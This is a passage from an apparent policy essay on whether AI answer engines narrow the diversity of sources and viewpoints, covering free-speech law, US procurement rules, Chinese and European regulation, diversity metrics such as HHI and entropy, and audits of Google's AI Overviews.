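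Free speech lawyers increasingly rely on the reader's rights as well as the company's. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to encounter ideas whatever their source. At a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights although Americans have a right to read him. Barthold now works for NetChoice, the trade association that brought the *Moody* case and whose members include Google. But Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which often criticizes the industry, also described government control over the viewpoints people see as probably the largest First Amendment danger. She disagreed with Barthold about the companies' rights, saying that many of developers' choices express nothing. The digital rights group EFF warns that if AI output had no protection at all, the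 government could ban chatbots that criticize it.

Constitutional protection can also benefit a foreign censor. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by democracy activists who said that the Chinese search engine Baidu was hiding their writings from American users on Beijing's behalf. The judge held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice of results.

### Ideological neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

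Opponents of diversity rules can point to how the US government has already acted on a demand for balanced AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed in July 2025, lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral and not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, although researchers investigate both with ordinary data. A model's report of evidence that landlords discriminate by race could therefore count as a research finding or, under the order's definition, as dogma.

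What the government considers bias also changes with elections. Joe Biden's administration wanted safeguards against discrimination by AI systems, and Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* describes Trump's view as the inverse.

The order applies only to government purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI. The limit to purchases matters because the government may not ban types of speech but may send a message through its spending, as Hughes (2025) explains in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*. Companies may also meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgments built into a model, for instance by showing the government its system prompt.

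Officials then softened some parts of the policy and hardened others. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, restated the principles without the reference to DEI. The instructions rely mostly on documents from vendors, and agencies that want more can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics. Hickok (2026) objected that this lets companies evaluate themselves.

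The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, went further in its draft contract terms. A March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply, but the June version required them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reports that the draft guidance also let the government test models for bias without revealing how. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

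The final version of the GSA's AI acquisition policy took effect on October 19, 2026. It requires only "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, and it drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. On October 20, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with Trump's principles was mandatory, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

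Nobody has shown that a company changed its public answers because of the order, and the industry got the strictest language removed. But a company that wants federal contracts now has a reason to avoid any answer that might fail a government test. Other officials have pressured AI companies without using contracts. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested such answers might be a deceptive business practice.

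### China's question banks

China regulates the content of answers directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard sets tests for these requirements. A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must pass. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A company cannot comply by having its model stay silent about politics, because the standard also requires at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

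Because these rules do not aim at diversity, they are poor evidence that a German diversity duty would end in censorship, but they are better evidence of what supervising AI answers requires. To check whether answers about rent control are diverse, an authority would also need a set of questions, a standard for acceptable answers and a pass mark. A later government could keep the procedure and change the standard. Even a well-meant standard is hard to write. A court, for example, rejected the FCC's attempt to express media diversity as a number.

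### False balance

An honest regulator could still make answers worse by giving weak claims equal standing with strong ones. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although scientists increasingly agreed on the human contribution. The reporters did this out of professional habit, without any law requiring it.

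Derek Koehler (2016) tested how such balance affects readers, using questions put to the same University of Chicago panel of economists that had voted on rent control. Some participants saw only how many economists took each side, while others saw the same numbers and a comment from each side. The comments made it harder to tell questions on which the economists nearly agreed from questions that divided them.

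If a rule required every answer on rent control to present two views, the few panelists who thought rent limits had improved affordable housing would get the same weight as the large majority who disagreed. But the trade-off between tenants' security and the supply of apartments does call for more than one view. A regulator would have to separate these two parts of the question, and opponents doubt it can do this for every subject people ask about.

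Britain deals with the problem by requiring "due" impartiality from broadcasters, which depends on the subject, so a program about vaccines need not give their opponents equal time. In 2018 the regulator Ofcom found that the BBC had broken accuracy rules by not challenging false claims about the climate by the former finance minister Nigel Lawson. But Ofcom had one recorded interview to judge, while an answer engine writes new text for millions of people a day.

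### Pluralism as part of free expression

American courts mostly ask whether the government has interfered with a speaker, while the European Court of Human Rights also expects states to secure pluralism. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects media pluralism in the same article as freedom of expression. In Germany, broadcasters have their freedom mainly to help the public form opinions. That resembles *Red Lion*, but the German Constitutional Court's 1981 ruling applies even if frequencies become plentiful. The Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the office of that state's premier, argues that the task of securing pluralism now extends to generative AI.

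European judges have accepted balance rules with severe penalties. After a series of milder sanctions, Moldova's regulator revoked the license of the television channel NIT in 2012 because its news favored the Communist Party, which was then in opposition. The decision took a critic of the government off the air. Ten years later the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of free expression, and supporters of pluralism law can cite the case as proof that a state may enforce balance if judges supervise it. Regulators in wealthier democracies also judge balance. France's Arcom, for instance, confirmed a warning to the radio station Europe 1 for one-sided election coverage, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

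Much therefore depends on who supervises. Germany's media authorities are independent of the government, and in the health portal case they acted against a company that was favoring a ministry. But regulators can lose their independence, as in Hungary, where the governing party chose every member of the media council after 2010. The council later refused to renew the license of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government. The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive and a political body, the main responsibility for supervising Google and ChatGPT.

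Supporters also suggest keeping viewpoints out of the rules. A duty to name sources applies equally to an answer that favors landlords and one that favors tenants. American law has some room for this approach. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement for cable companies to carry local television stations, whatever those stations broadcast, partly because it preserved many sources of information. But rules about sources can still require judgments about content. Oster and Busch also want especially trustworthy providers to be easy to find, which requires somebody to decide which providers are trustworthy.

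### How German and EU law weigh the operator's rights

AI systems have no fundamental rights under the prevailing German view, but their operators do. According to Oster and Busch, an operator can invoke its freedom to do business and, in principle, its freedom of communication, and the latter limits regulation more strictly. Some German scholars would deny operators freedom of communication, because the Constitutional Court does not protect factual claims that are deliberately or demonstrably false. Oster and Busch reply that this exception applies to deception, such as attributing invented statements to a real person. A company that uses AI to communicate is choosing its medium, as any speaker may. Freedom of communication also protects passing on other people's statements, so Google would keep this freedom even if a court decided that the AI answers were not its own.

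Courts set limits on this freedom using a proportionality test. They ask whether a rule serves a legitimate aim and can achieve it, whether a milder rule would work as well, and whether the burden is reasonable. For AI answers, Oster and Busch expect courts to consider how far a human decision shaped the text. Courts would weigh this against the public's interest in forming opinions without distortion, for example from election interference or one-sided power over opinion, and against other speakers' interest in a fair chance to be heard. They would also count any contribution the answers make to public debate in the operator's favor.

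Giving weight to human decisions favors owners who impose their opinions on AI answers, the ones pluralism lawyers worry about most. If nobody at Google decided what its answers should convey about rent control, the company's claim to free expression is weak. xAI's claim would be stronger, because Musk's changes to Grok's answers had a human opinion behind them. A court that wanted to restrain such an owner would have to rely on the public's interest. Some companies weaken their own claims, as in a Kiel case about false, AI-generated business information, which Oster and Busch cite. The defendant did not invoke freedom of expression, because it said it only wanted to serve its users and had no particular opinion to spread.

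The EU's Court of Justice has weighed pluralism against business interests with different results. In 2013 it upheld a rule that lets broadcasters show short news extracts from events to which a rival holds exclusive rights, for no more than the cost of access. In 2020 it rejected an Italian law that had prevented the French company Vivendi from keeping a large stake in Mediaset, Berlusconi's television group. Italy argued that the law protected pluralism, but its revenue thresholds were not clearly connected to a company's influence over media content. A duty to show sources would probably survive such a review. A duty to include the tenants' side would be harder to defend, because the authority would have to explain how it decided which sides exist and why no milder rule would work.

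## How the diversity of sources and answers can be measured

Whether AI answers are less diverse than search results depends partly on what researchers count. They can count the outlets an engine cites, the viewpoints and facts in its answers, or the people who rely on each company. These counts can lead to opposite conclusions, and choosing among them involves a judgment about why diversity matters.

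### Concentration among cited sources

To measure source concentration, a researcher puts a set of questions to an engine and records how often it cites each outlet. An outlet's share (s) is its percentage of all the citations. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A results page that links once to each of ten outlets gives every outlet a 10% share, so its HHI is 10 × 10² = 1,000. A hypothetical answer engine that cites eight outlets, with shares of 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5%, has an HHI of 1,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 + (4 × 25) = 2,300. Competition authorities usually regard a market with an HHI of about 2,000 as highly concentrated, but they use that threshold to judge mergers, and it has no special meaning for public debate.

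The effective number of sources is easier to interpret:

Effective number = 10,000 ÷ HHI

The effective number of outlets is 10 for the results page and about 4.3 for the engine, which means the engine's citations are as concentrated as if they were split equally among slightly more than four outlets.

Squaring the shares gives large outlets most of the influence on the result. The largest outlet contributes 1,600 of the 2,300 points, while the four smallest contribute 100 between them. A researcher can therefore miss a few minor outlets without changing the HHI much, but the HHI also barely changes when minor outlets disappear.

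Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, is more sensitive to small outlets. It measures how hard it is to guess which outlet the next citation will go to. With p as each outlet's share written as a fraction:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy (H) is zero if one outlet gets every citation. Raising e to the power H gives another effective number, which is 10 for the results page and 5.7 for the engine. If one new outlet replaced the engine's four smallest and took their combined 20% of citations, the effective number would fall by 24% when calculated from entropy but only 12% when calculated from the HHI. Entropy is therefore the better measure for a researcher who worries about losing small, specialized sources.

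The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, runs from 0, when all outlets have equal shares, to almost 1. With the shares in order from smallest to largest:

G = 2 × (1s₁ + 2s₂ + … + ns₍ₙ₎) ÷ 100n − (n + 1) ÷ n

For the engine, this is (2 × 620) ÷ 800 − 9 ÷ 8 = 0.425. However, the Gini coefficient is a poor measure of diversity by itself. An engine that cites only two outlets, equally often, scores a perfect 0, just like the page with ten. The result also depends on whether the researcher includes outlets that the engine could have cited but did not. Adding two such outlets raises the engine's coefficient to 0.54.

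| Measure | Ten equal outlets | Engine citing eight outlets |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| Effective number, from HHI | 10 | 4.3 |
| Shannon entropy | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 10 | 5.7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.425 |

None of these measures can show whether two services use the same sources. For that, researchers use Jaccard overlap:

J = outlets on both lists ÷ outlets on either list

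If an answer engine cites eight outlets and six of them are among the ten on the results page, the two lists contain 12 different outlets and their Jaccard overlap is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. This measure ignores how often each service cites an outlet, so two engines that cite the same eight outlets score 1 even if one relies mainly on a tabloid and the other on an encyclopedia.

Low overlap between two engines can also mean that each engine's sources change from run to run. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran the same queries two months apart and found that AI Overviews shared only 18% of their pages across the two runs, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. Researchers who compare two engines therefore need to run each query several times and measure how much each engine's sources overlap between runs.

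### One engine or the whole system

Suppose the public uses three answer engines equally, and each has the citation profile of the invented engine. If all three cite the same outlets in the same proportions, the system's HHI is 2,300, the same as each engine's. If they have no outlets in common, the system draws on 24 outlets, each with a third of the share it has within its own engine. The system's HHI is then 3 × 2,300 × (1/3)², or about 767, which is equivalent to 13 equal sources. The system would be more diverse than the results page, even though each engine alone is less diverse than that page.

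That result depends on people using the three engines equally. If one has 90% of use and the others 5% each, the HHI is 2,300 × (0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or about 1,875. The effective number of sources drops from 13 to 5.3, even though the engines still cite 24 different outlets.

A study should therefore report the HHI of each engine and of the whole system, weighted by use. Someone who uses only one engine gets the equivalent of 4.3 sources, whatever the others cite. The system's HHI is closer to what media lawyers mean by external pluralism, and it can indicate healthy diversity only if people use different engines. The weights are open to dispute because Google's lead depends on whether one counts traffic, searches or people.

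Giving each of the ten links on a results page an equal share overstates the page's diversity, because most people look mainly at the top. If the second link gets half as much attention as the first, the third link a third as much, and so on, the page's HHI rises to about 1,800 and its effective number of sources falls to 5.5. On that assumption, most of the gap between the page and the engine disappears, which supports the defenders of AI answers.

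Researchers also have to choose between pooling all the answers and measuring each one separately. If an engine answers 100 questions and cites one different outlet each time, its pooled HHI is 100, equivalent to 100 equal sources. If a second engine cites the same ten outlets equally in every answer, its pooled HHI is 1,000. The first engine is ten times as diverse by the pooled figure, even though its readers see only one source per answer and the second engine's readers see ten. Pooled figures are useful for studying which publishers get attention, but the average per answer is more informative about exposure diversity.

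### Viewpoints and claims in the text

An engine can cite ten outlets and take the same argument from all of them, so researchers also need to measure the text. The simplest measure is coverage:

Coverage = viewpoints in the answer ÷ viewpoints on a list

Coverage is the share of positions on a prepared list that an answer mentions. A list for rent control might contain six positions: that it protects sitting tenants, reduces supply, hurts newcomers, discourages repairs, infringes owners' rights, and does not go far enough. An answer that mentions four of these has 67% coverage. But coverage ignores how much space each position gets, so half a sentence about tenants counts as much as three paragraphs about landlords. It also depends on someone's judgment about which positions to list.

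Researchers can avoid writing the list themselves by collecting every point about the topic that appears in any engine's answer or results page, but the list will then lack any viewpoint missing from all of them. Coverage is still a useful check on citation counts. Kirsten and colleagues found that engines often covered similar shares of a topic even when some consulted far more pages than others.

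A second approach measures the spread of distinct claims without deciding in advance which ones matter. In the comparison of 27 models with a search baseline described earlier, Augenstein gave each model 200 differently worded requests about every topic. A language model split the responses into single claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other. The score is the effective number of claims, calculated from the entropy of these groups, so a model with twice the score is twice as diverse. GPT-5's average of 2,621 means that its responses on a typical topic were as varied as if it had drawn equally on 2,621 different claims.

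A fair comparison has to account for sample size, because longer samples contain more claims. Even samples of equal size understate the gap between a repetitive model and a varied one, since 1,000 claims may cover nearly everything the repetitive model would produce but much less of what the varied one would. Augenstein therefore estimated how complete each sample was from the claims that occurred only once or twice, since a large number of these suggests that many others remain unseen. Augenstein then cut the more complete samples down to match the least complete one.

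The software groups two claims together only if each implies the other. "Rent control reduced the supply of rental housing by 15%" implies that rent control reduced supply, but the reverse does not hold, so the two statements count as different claims. The software also misses some matches, which makes answers look more varied than they are. In a check, about 14% of the claims it had left out of a group belonged there.

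A more serious limitation for pluralism is that distinct claims can all come from one side. An answer with 40 separate facts from a landlords' association would score higher than one that fairly set out ten arguments from each side. Invented facts also raise the score, and Augenstein recommends reading it alongside measures of accuracy and relevance.

### Comparing content with a benchmark

Researchers who study news recommenders, the software that suggests articles to readers, distinguish between descriptive and normative diversity. Descriptive diversity means only that the items differ from each other. A list with one article on housing, one on football and one on gardening has high descriptive diversity. Normative diversity means that the selection serves a democratic purpose, as *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) explains.

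The most developed measure of normative diversity comes from Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*. It compares the mix of content a reader receives with a benchmark mix. First, software labels each article, for instance by the political parties it mentions. It then calculates each label's share of the recommendations, giving the second article half the weight of the first, the third a third, and so on. Finally it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these shares (Q) and the benchmark (P):

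JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and H is again entropy, now with base-2 logarithms. The RADio score is the square root of the result. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose the pages available on rent control are split equally between the landlords' and tenants' sides, but an answer gives the landlords' side 80% of its space. M is then 65% and 35%, the divergence is 0.934 − 0.5 − 0.361 = 0.073, and the score is 0.27. An answer that gave the tenants' side 80% would get the same score, because the score measures how far an answer departs from the benchmark, but not in which direction.

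RADio has five scores, which differ in what they compare:

- Calibration compares the topics and reading difficulty of the recommendations with those of articles the reader chose before.
- Fragmentation compares the news events recommended to one reader with those recommended to another.
- Activation compares how emotional the recommended articles are with the articles available.
- Representation compares the political viewpoints in the two sets.
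- Alternative voices compares how often minority and majority speakers appear in them.

Whether a higher diversity score is better depends on the goal. Vrijenhoek and colleagues take their goals from four models of democracy described by Natali Helberger, the media lawyer who applied the idea of opinion power to platforms. The liberal model prioritizes personal choice, so different readers may see different news. The other three differ on how much space each side should get. If 80% of the available articles side with landlords, an answer would keep that proportion under the participatory model, give both sides equal space under the deliberative model, and give more space to tenants under the critical model.

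Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to the media organization. They tested six recommendation methods on data from MSN News readers in 2019, and random selection scored highest on every measure, though they did not conclude that newsrooms should pick articles at random. *D-RDW* (2025) sets target values and ranks systems by how close they come, so the highest score is not automatically the best.

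The labels are the weakest part of the method. In the MSN test, a "minority voice" was any person named in an article whom the software could not match to a Wikipedia page. A landlord without a page would therefore count as one, but a tenant activist with a page would not. The formula also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not intend their scores as thresholds or strict rules.

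Researchers would have to adapt RADio for answer engines. A written answer has no ranking, so they would need to decide whether the opening sentence counts for more than the last. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) offers one solution, which is to turn off the ranking weights. It also measures frames, the angles from which articles present an issue, instead of party names. Frames suit AI answers better, since an answer can present rent control as a question of economics or of fairness without mentioning any party.

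### What the figures leave out

Outlets with different names can have the same owner. An engine that cites the Daily Mail, the Mail on Sunday, the i, Metro and The Guardian equally has an HHI of 2,000, or five effective sources. But DMG Media publishes the first four, so the HHI by owner is 80² + 20² = 6,800, or about 1.5 effective sources. DMG Media already controls 43% of Britain's national newspaper market, according to *The Daily Mail/Telegraph buyout* by the Media Reform Coalition, a campaign group that opposes DMG Media's purchase of the Telegraph. The group calculates that the purchase would raise DMG Media's share of national circulation to 48% (Media Reform Coalition, 2026).

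Outlets with the same owner do not always share the same opinion. A study for the FCC compared ten newspapers' coverage of the 2000 presidential campaign with that of television stations under the same ownership, and found that in half of the pairs the coverage leaned in noticeably different directions. The study was small and had no comparison group of independent outlets. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to calculate concentration both by outlet and by owner, and to assume that the true level lies between the two results.

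Independent owners can also publish the same report. If the three largest sources of the invented engine all printed one news agency's article about a vote on rent control, 70% of the citations would lead back to that article. Counting those three sources as one raises the HHI from 2,300 to 5,100 and cuts the effective number of sources to two. The Media Reform Coalition has asked the British regulator Ofcom to give separate weight to such "wholesale" suppliers of news. To do this for AI answers, researchers would have to compare the texts of the cited pages, since an engine's list of links does not show where a newspaper got its story.

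Citation counts also assume that each source contributed to the answer. An answer may take nearly everything from one study and add four links that support a date or a definition. Engineers can test a source's contribution by removing the source, generating the answer again and seeing what changes. Outside researchers usually cannot, because they do not control which pages Google gives to its model. Citation counts miss what a model draws from its training, and an HHI cannot be calculated for an answer without citations. Kirsten and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o in which the model determined when to search, and it consulted less than one page per query on average.

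Finally, the choice of questions can change the result. In Kirsten and colleagues' study, AI Overviews used more than 30 pages for about 2% of queries, typically open questions such as which jobs AI will replace. They used two or fewer for short factual questions. An audit full of questions about capital cities would therefore make an engine look narrow, even though one good source is enough to answer them. Researchers' questions may also differ from those people actually ask. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, Nielsen used the HHI to compare four AI tools with earlier ways of reaching the news. The AI figures came from 100 hypothetical British queries, whereas most of the older figures came from tracking real users, and Nielsen warns that the two are not directly comparable.

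### The FCC's Diversity Index

The best-known attempt to base media law on one of these formulas failed because of the weights it used. Since the 1970s the FCC had banned companies from owning both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. In June 2003 it decided to replace the ban with limits that depended on the size of the local market. The FCC's *Broadcast Ownership Rules, Cross-Ownership of Broadcast Stations and Newspapers* (2003) argued that owners probably influence the views their outlets express, though it admitted the evidence was inconclusive. The FCC created the Diversity Index, a version of the HHI, to find the markets where mergers would do the most harm.

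The FCC used a survey about where people got local news to give television a weight of 33.8%, radio 24.9%, daily newspapers 20.2%, weekly newspapers 8.6% and the internet 12.5%. It then divided each medium's weight equally among the outlets in a city. New York had 23 television stations, so each received 1/23 of 33.8%, or about 1.5%. Finally, the FCC added up the shares of outlets with the same owner, squared each owner's total and summed the squares.

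Media companies and citizens' groups challenged the new limits. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted the HHI as a starting point but sent the limits back to the FCC. It objected mainly to the equal shares. The television station of Dutchess Community College counted for 1.5% of New York's diversity, while the New York Times Company's newspaper and radio station together counted for 1.4%. The judges wrote that accepting this would require them "to abandon both logic and reality".

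The FCC had argued that current audiences are an unreliable guide to future ones, and that measuring news audiences would force it to decide which programs were news. The court rejected these arguments because the FCC had already used audience data to weight the different media, and had avoided judging programs in its survey by asking people where they got their news.

The court also objected to the weight the FCC's index gave the internet. Most people who read local news online were visiting the websites of local newspapers and television stations, which added no independent viewpoint. The FCC had excluded cable television because of similar doubts but still counted the internet. It had also applied the index inconsistently. In cities with five television stations, it allowed a type of merger that raised the index by 393 points and prohibited another that raised it by 376.

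The court's objection was to an unjustified assumption that outlets of the same type "make an equal contribution to diversity and competition", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC Media Ownership Rules*. The court did not hold that diversity cannot be expressed as a number. The FCC adopted a different rule on newspapers and broadcasters in December 2007.

A study of answer engines could easily repeat both mistakes. If it gave Google and a little-used rival equal weight, it would produce the reassuring 767 of the earlier example instead of 1,875, the figure weighted by use. If it counted an AI Overview and the newspaper article it summarizes as two voices, it would repeat the error about newspaper websites. But the FCC's worry about changing audiences is more reasonable for AI than it was for television, because shares of use can change within months, so researchers would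 have to update the weights often.

### Measuring a company's share of public attention

British and German regulators measure each company's share of public attention in different ways. Newspaper circulation and television ratings are not comparable, so in 2010 Ofcom, the British regulator, proposed a measure called share of references, based on a single survey for all media. Respondents say which news sources they use and how often. Their mentions are added up, with more weight for frequent use, and each provider's percentage of the total is calculated.

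Ofcom's *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015) considers how many sources are available, but warns that this number means little without data on how many people use them. Ofcom's *Annex 2* adds measures of how many people a source reaches and whether people rely on one source or several. The LSE Media Policy Project's *Ofcom's plurality framework* (2015) criticizes the dependence on surveys, because people misremember what they read and may give answers that make them look good. This problem is probably worse for AI Overviews, which people often see without asking for them.

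In its latest survey, for 2025–26, Ofcom tries to capture such use by telling people to include sources they came across passively. The survey also uses a broader definition of news. Ofcom therefore cautions against comparing the results with those from earlier years, which leaves a break in the British data just as AI answers were spreading.

It is also unclear whether to count The Guardian, ChatGPT or both when ChatGPT summarizes a Guardian article. *Ofcom's plurality framework*, by the Media Reform Coalition, warns that including digital services alongside news outlets can count the same news twice. But leaving ChatGPT out would ignore its power to choose the summary's content and wording. Separate totals for companies that report news and those that present it would avoid both errors.

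Germany's State Media Treaty instead uses the threshold described earlier, normally 30% of the television audience. A threshold gives companies and courts a clear limit, which the Media Reform Coalition found lacking in Ofcom's framework. But it applies to each company separately. Three companies with 29% each and a fourth with 13% would all stay below 30%, although the HHI would be almost 2,700. In *(Un-)Level Playing Field im Medienbereich*, a report for the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, Wellbrock (2026) recommends a test that covers all media.

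The economist Andrea Prat proposed a measure that gives more weight to people who depend on one source. In *Media Power* (2018), Prat defines a source's attention share as the fraction of each person's news attention that goes to that source, averaged across the population. Prat uses attention shares to estimate the most that an owner could influence an election by slanting all of its outlets.

The three measures can give very different results for the same company. In a hypothetical population of two, Anna uses ten news sources once a day each, including an answer engine, and Ben uses only the engine, also once a day. The engine receives two of their 11 daily uses, so its share of references is 18%. Its attention share is 55%, the average of Anna's 10% and Ben's 100%. Its share of the television audience is zero. The engine would exceed a 30% limit only if the law used attention share.

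Of the three, attention share comes closest to measuring what pluralism lawyers fear, because Ben has nothing to check the engine's answers against. It is also the hardest to calculate, since it requires data on all the news each person follows. The result for news would probably still be low, because so few people rely mainly on chatbots for it. It could be much higher for background questions, such as whether rent control works, which surveys of news use tend to miss.

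## Whether AI answers draw on fewer sources than search results

Across all topics, researchers have shown that Google's AI Overviews cite different websites from the results page below them, but not that they cite fewer. The evidence of narrowing is stronger for news, where a handful of outlets receive a large share of the citations, but hardly anyone has put the same news questions to both an answer engine and ordinary search.

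Five audits provide most of the evidence. Aral and colleagues sent about 12,000 English queries to Google in 2024 and again in 2025, simulating searches from 243 countries and collecting 2.8 million results. Kirsten and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with AI Overviews and four other AI search tools. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results with AI Overviews and Gemini. Xu and colleagues used whatever Americans were searching for each day. Yang studied real conversations instead of test queries, but had no results page to compare them with.

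| Audit | Queries | Dates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 24,069 conversations containing 366,087 citations | March–May 2025 | 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity |
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372, mostly from public collections of questions, each run in both years | October–November 2024, August–November 2025 | AI Overviews and first-page results |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706 on general knowledge, politics, science, products and trends | September 2025 | Five AI tools and Google's top 100 results |
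| Grossman and colleagues | 11,500, including 5,000 real searches | December 7–8, 2025 | AI Overviews, Gemini and first-page results |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches, half of them about sports | March 13–April 21, 2026 | AI Overviews and every link on the same page |

### Different sites, in similar numbers

The audits agree most closely on how many of the sites cited in AI answers also appear in search results. In the study by Kirsten and colleagues, an average of 53% of the websites cited by an AI Overview were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing even from the top 100. Xu and colleagues reported a much lower figure, 29.8%, because they checked every link on the first page. When they checked only the top ten links, 52% of the cited sites were missing, almost the same as in the earlier study.

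Grossman and colleagues compared the individual pages in AI Overviews and search results and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.18. Two AI Overviews generated at the same time for the same query had an overlap of 0.66, so random variation explains little of the difference between the overviews and the results.

AI Overviews in this audit cited slightly more sources on average than the results page listed (9.2 versus 8.8), although the two sets of sources overlapped little. Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with Google's own AI Overviews, scoring 0.14 and 0.23 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to links near the top. A person who switches from Google to Bing therefore changes sources at least as much as one who starts reading the AI Overview.

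Xu and colleagues measured concentration most directly. The five websites that AI Overviews cited most received 20.0% of the citations, while the five most common websites on the accompanying first pages of search results received 47.0% of the links. For the top 100 websites, the shares were 57.1% and 72.3%.

These figures exaggerate how much more diverse the AI Overviews were. The researchers collected about 32 links per results page, far more than the traditional ten. Half of those links led to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and similar platforms, compared with only 14.2% of the citations in AI Overviews. YouTube counts as one website in these totals, so a results page with five videos about rent control by five different people would look highly concentrated. When Grossman and colleagues counted only the ordinary results, they found that AI Overviews cited YouTube more often than search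 did.

### Whether small sites lose out

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary search results to the 1,000 most popular websites and less often to the rest.

Two other audits found the opposite. In the audit by Kirsten and colleagues, 34% of the sites in AI Overviews were in the top 1,000, compared with 38% of those in ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues found closer shares, 36.5% and 37.8%, but a much wider gap for the source listed first, which was in the top 1,000 for 40.0% of AI Overviews and 52.7% of results pages.

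The dates cannot explain this conflict, because two of the three teams collected data in September 2025 and the third in December. The queries probably cannot either, since all three teams drew on overlapping public collections of questions. But the teams used different popularity rankings. Aral and colleagues used a list from the technology company Cisco, which counts how often devices look up a web address and so includes automatic requests from apps. The other two teams used Tranco, an academic ranking that combines several lists.

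Geography may also matter, because Aral and colleagues covered the whole world, and ordinary results outside the United States may include more small local sites. However, Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches from Germany and found only minor differences.

The supplement to Aral and colleagues' paper gives another reason for caution. Of the sites cited in AI Overviews, 23.3% were not on Cisco's list of the top million, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results. This is hard to reconcile with a loss of little-visited sites, although the main result could differ from these totals because it averages over individual searches. The better-supported conclusion for American users is that AI Overviews cite slightly less popular sites than search does, but the question is open for the rest of the world.

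### How varied the answers are

Aral and colleagues also found that AI Overviews were less varied than results pages in every category of query. They converted each overview sentence and each results-page snippet into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the average distance between the sentences in an overview and between the snippets on a results page. A larger average distance means that the sentences or snippets differ more in meaning.

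Some of the difference comes from the format. The sentences in an answer follow from one another, whereas ten snippets are written separately by ten authors. The measure is also more sensitive to differences in subject than to differences in opinion. "Rent control helps tenants" and "rent control hurts tenants" would probably score as similar because they use nearly the same words about the same subject. The finding is good evidence that an AI Overview reads more uniformly than a results page, but weaker evidence that it contains fewer points of view.

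Kirsten and colleagues came closer to measuring content. They used a language model to list the main concepts that any of the tools mentioned for a query, then checked how many each tool covered. On average, the AI tools covered between 71% and 78% of the concepts, and ordinary results covered 78%. The difference was larger on the queries where the tools agreed least, which were often vague or ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?". On those queries, ordinary results typically covered 67% of the concepts and AI Overviews 55%.

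The comparison included only the titles and snippets from ordinary search, and the full pages contained more. An AI Overview therefore covers about as much as a reader would learn from skimming the results page, but less than they would learn from opening the links.

AI answers lose disagreement between sources more easily than they lose topics. In a separate test with questions that allow only yes, no or a mixed answer, all ten ordinary search results supported the same answer for 16% of the questions. The AI tools gave a mixed answer 26% of the time and a plain yes or no otherwise. A language model did the labeling, and some snippets probably did not address the question, so the pages may have disagreed less than the 16% suggests. Still, the gap supports the warning by Lee and colleagues that a summary can obscure disagreement.

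### The jump in answers about Covid

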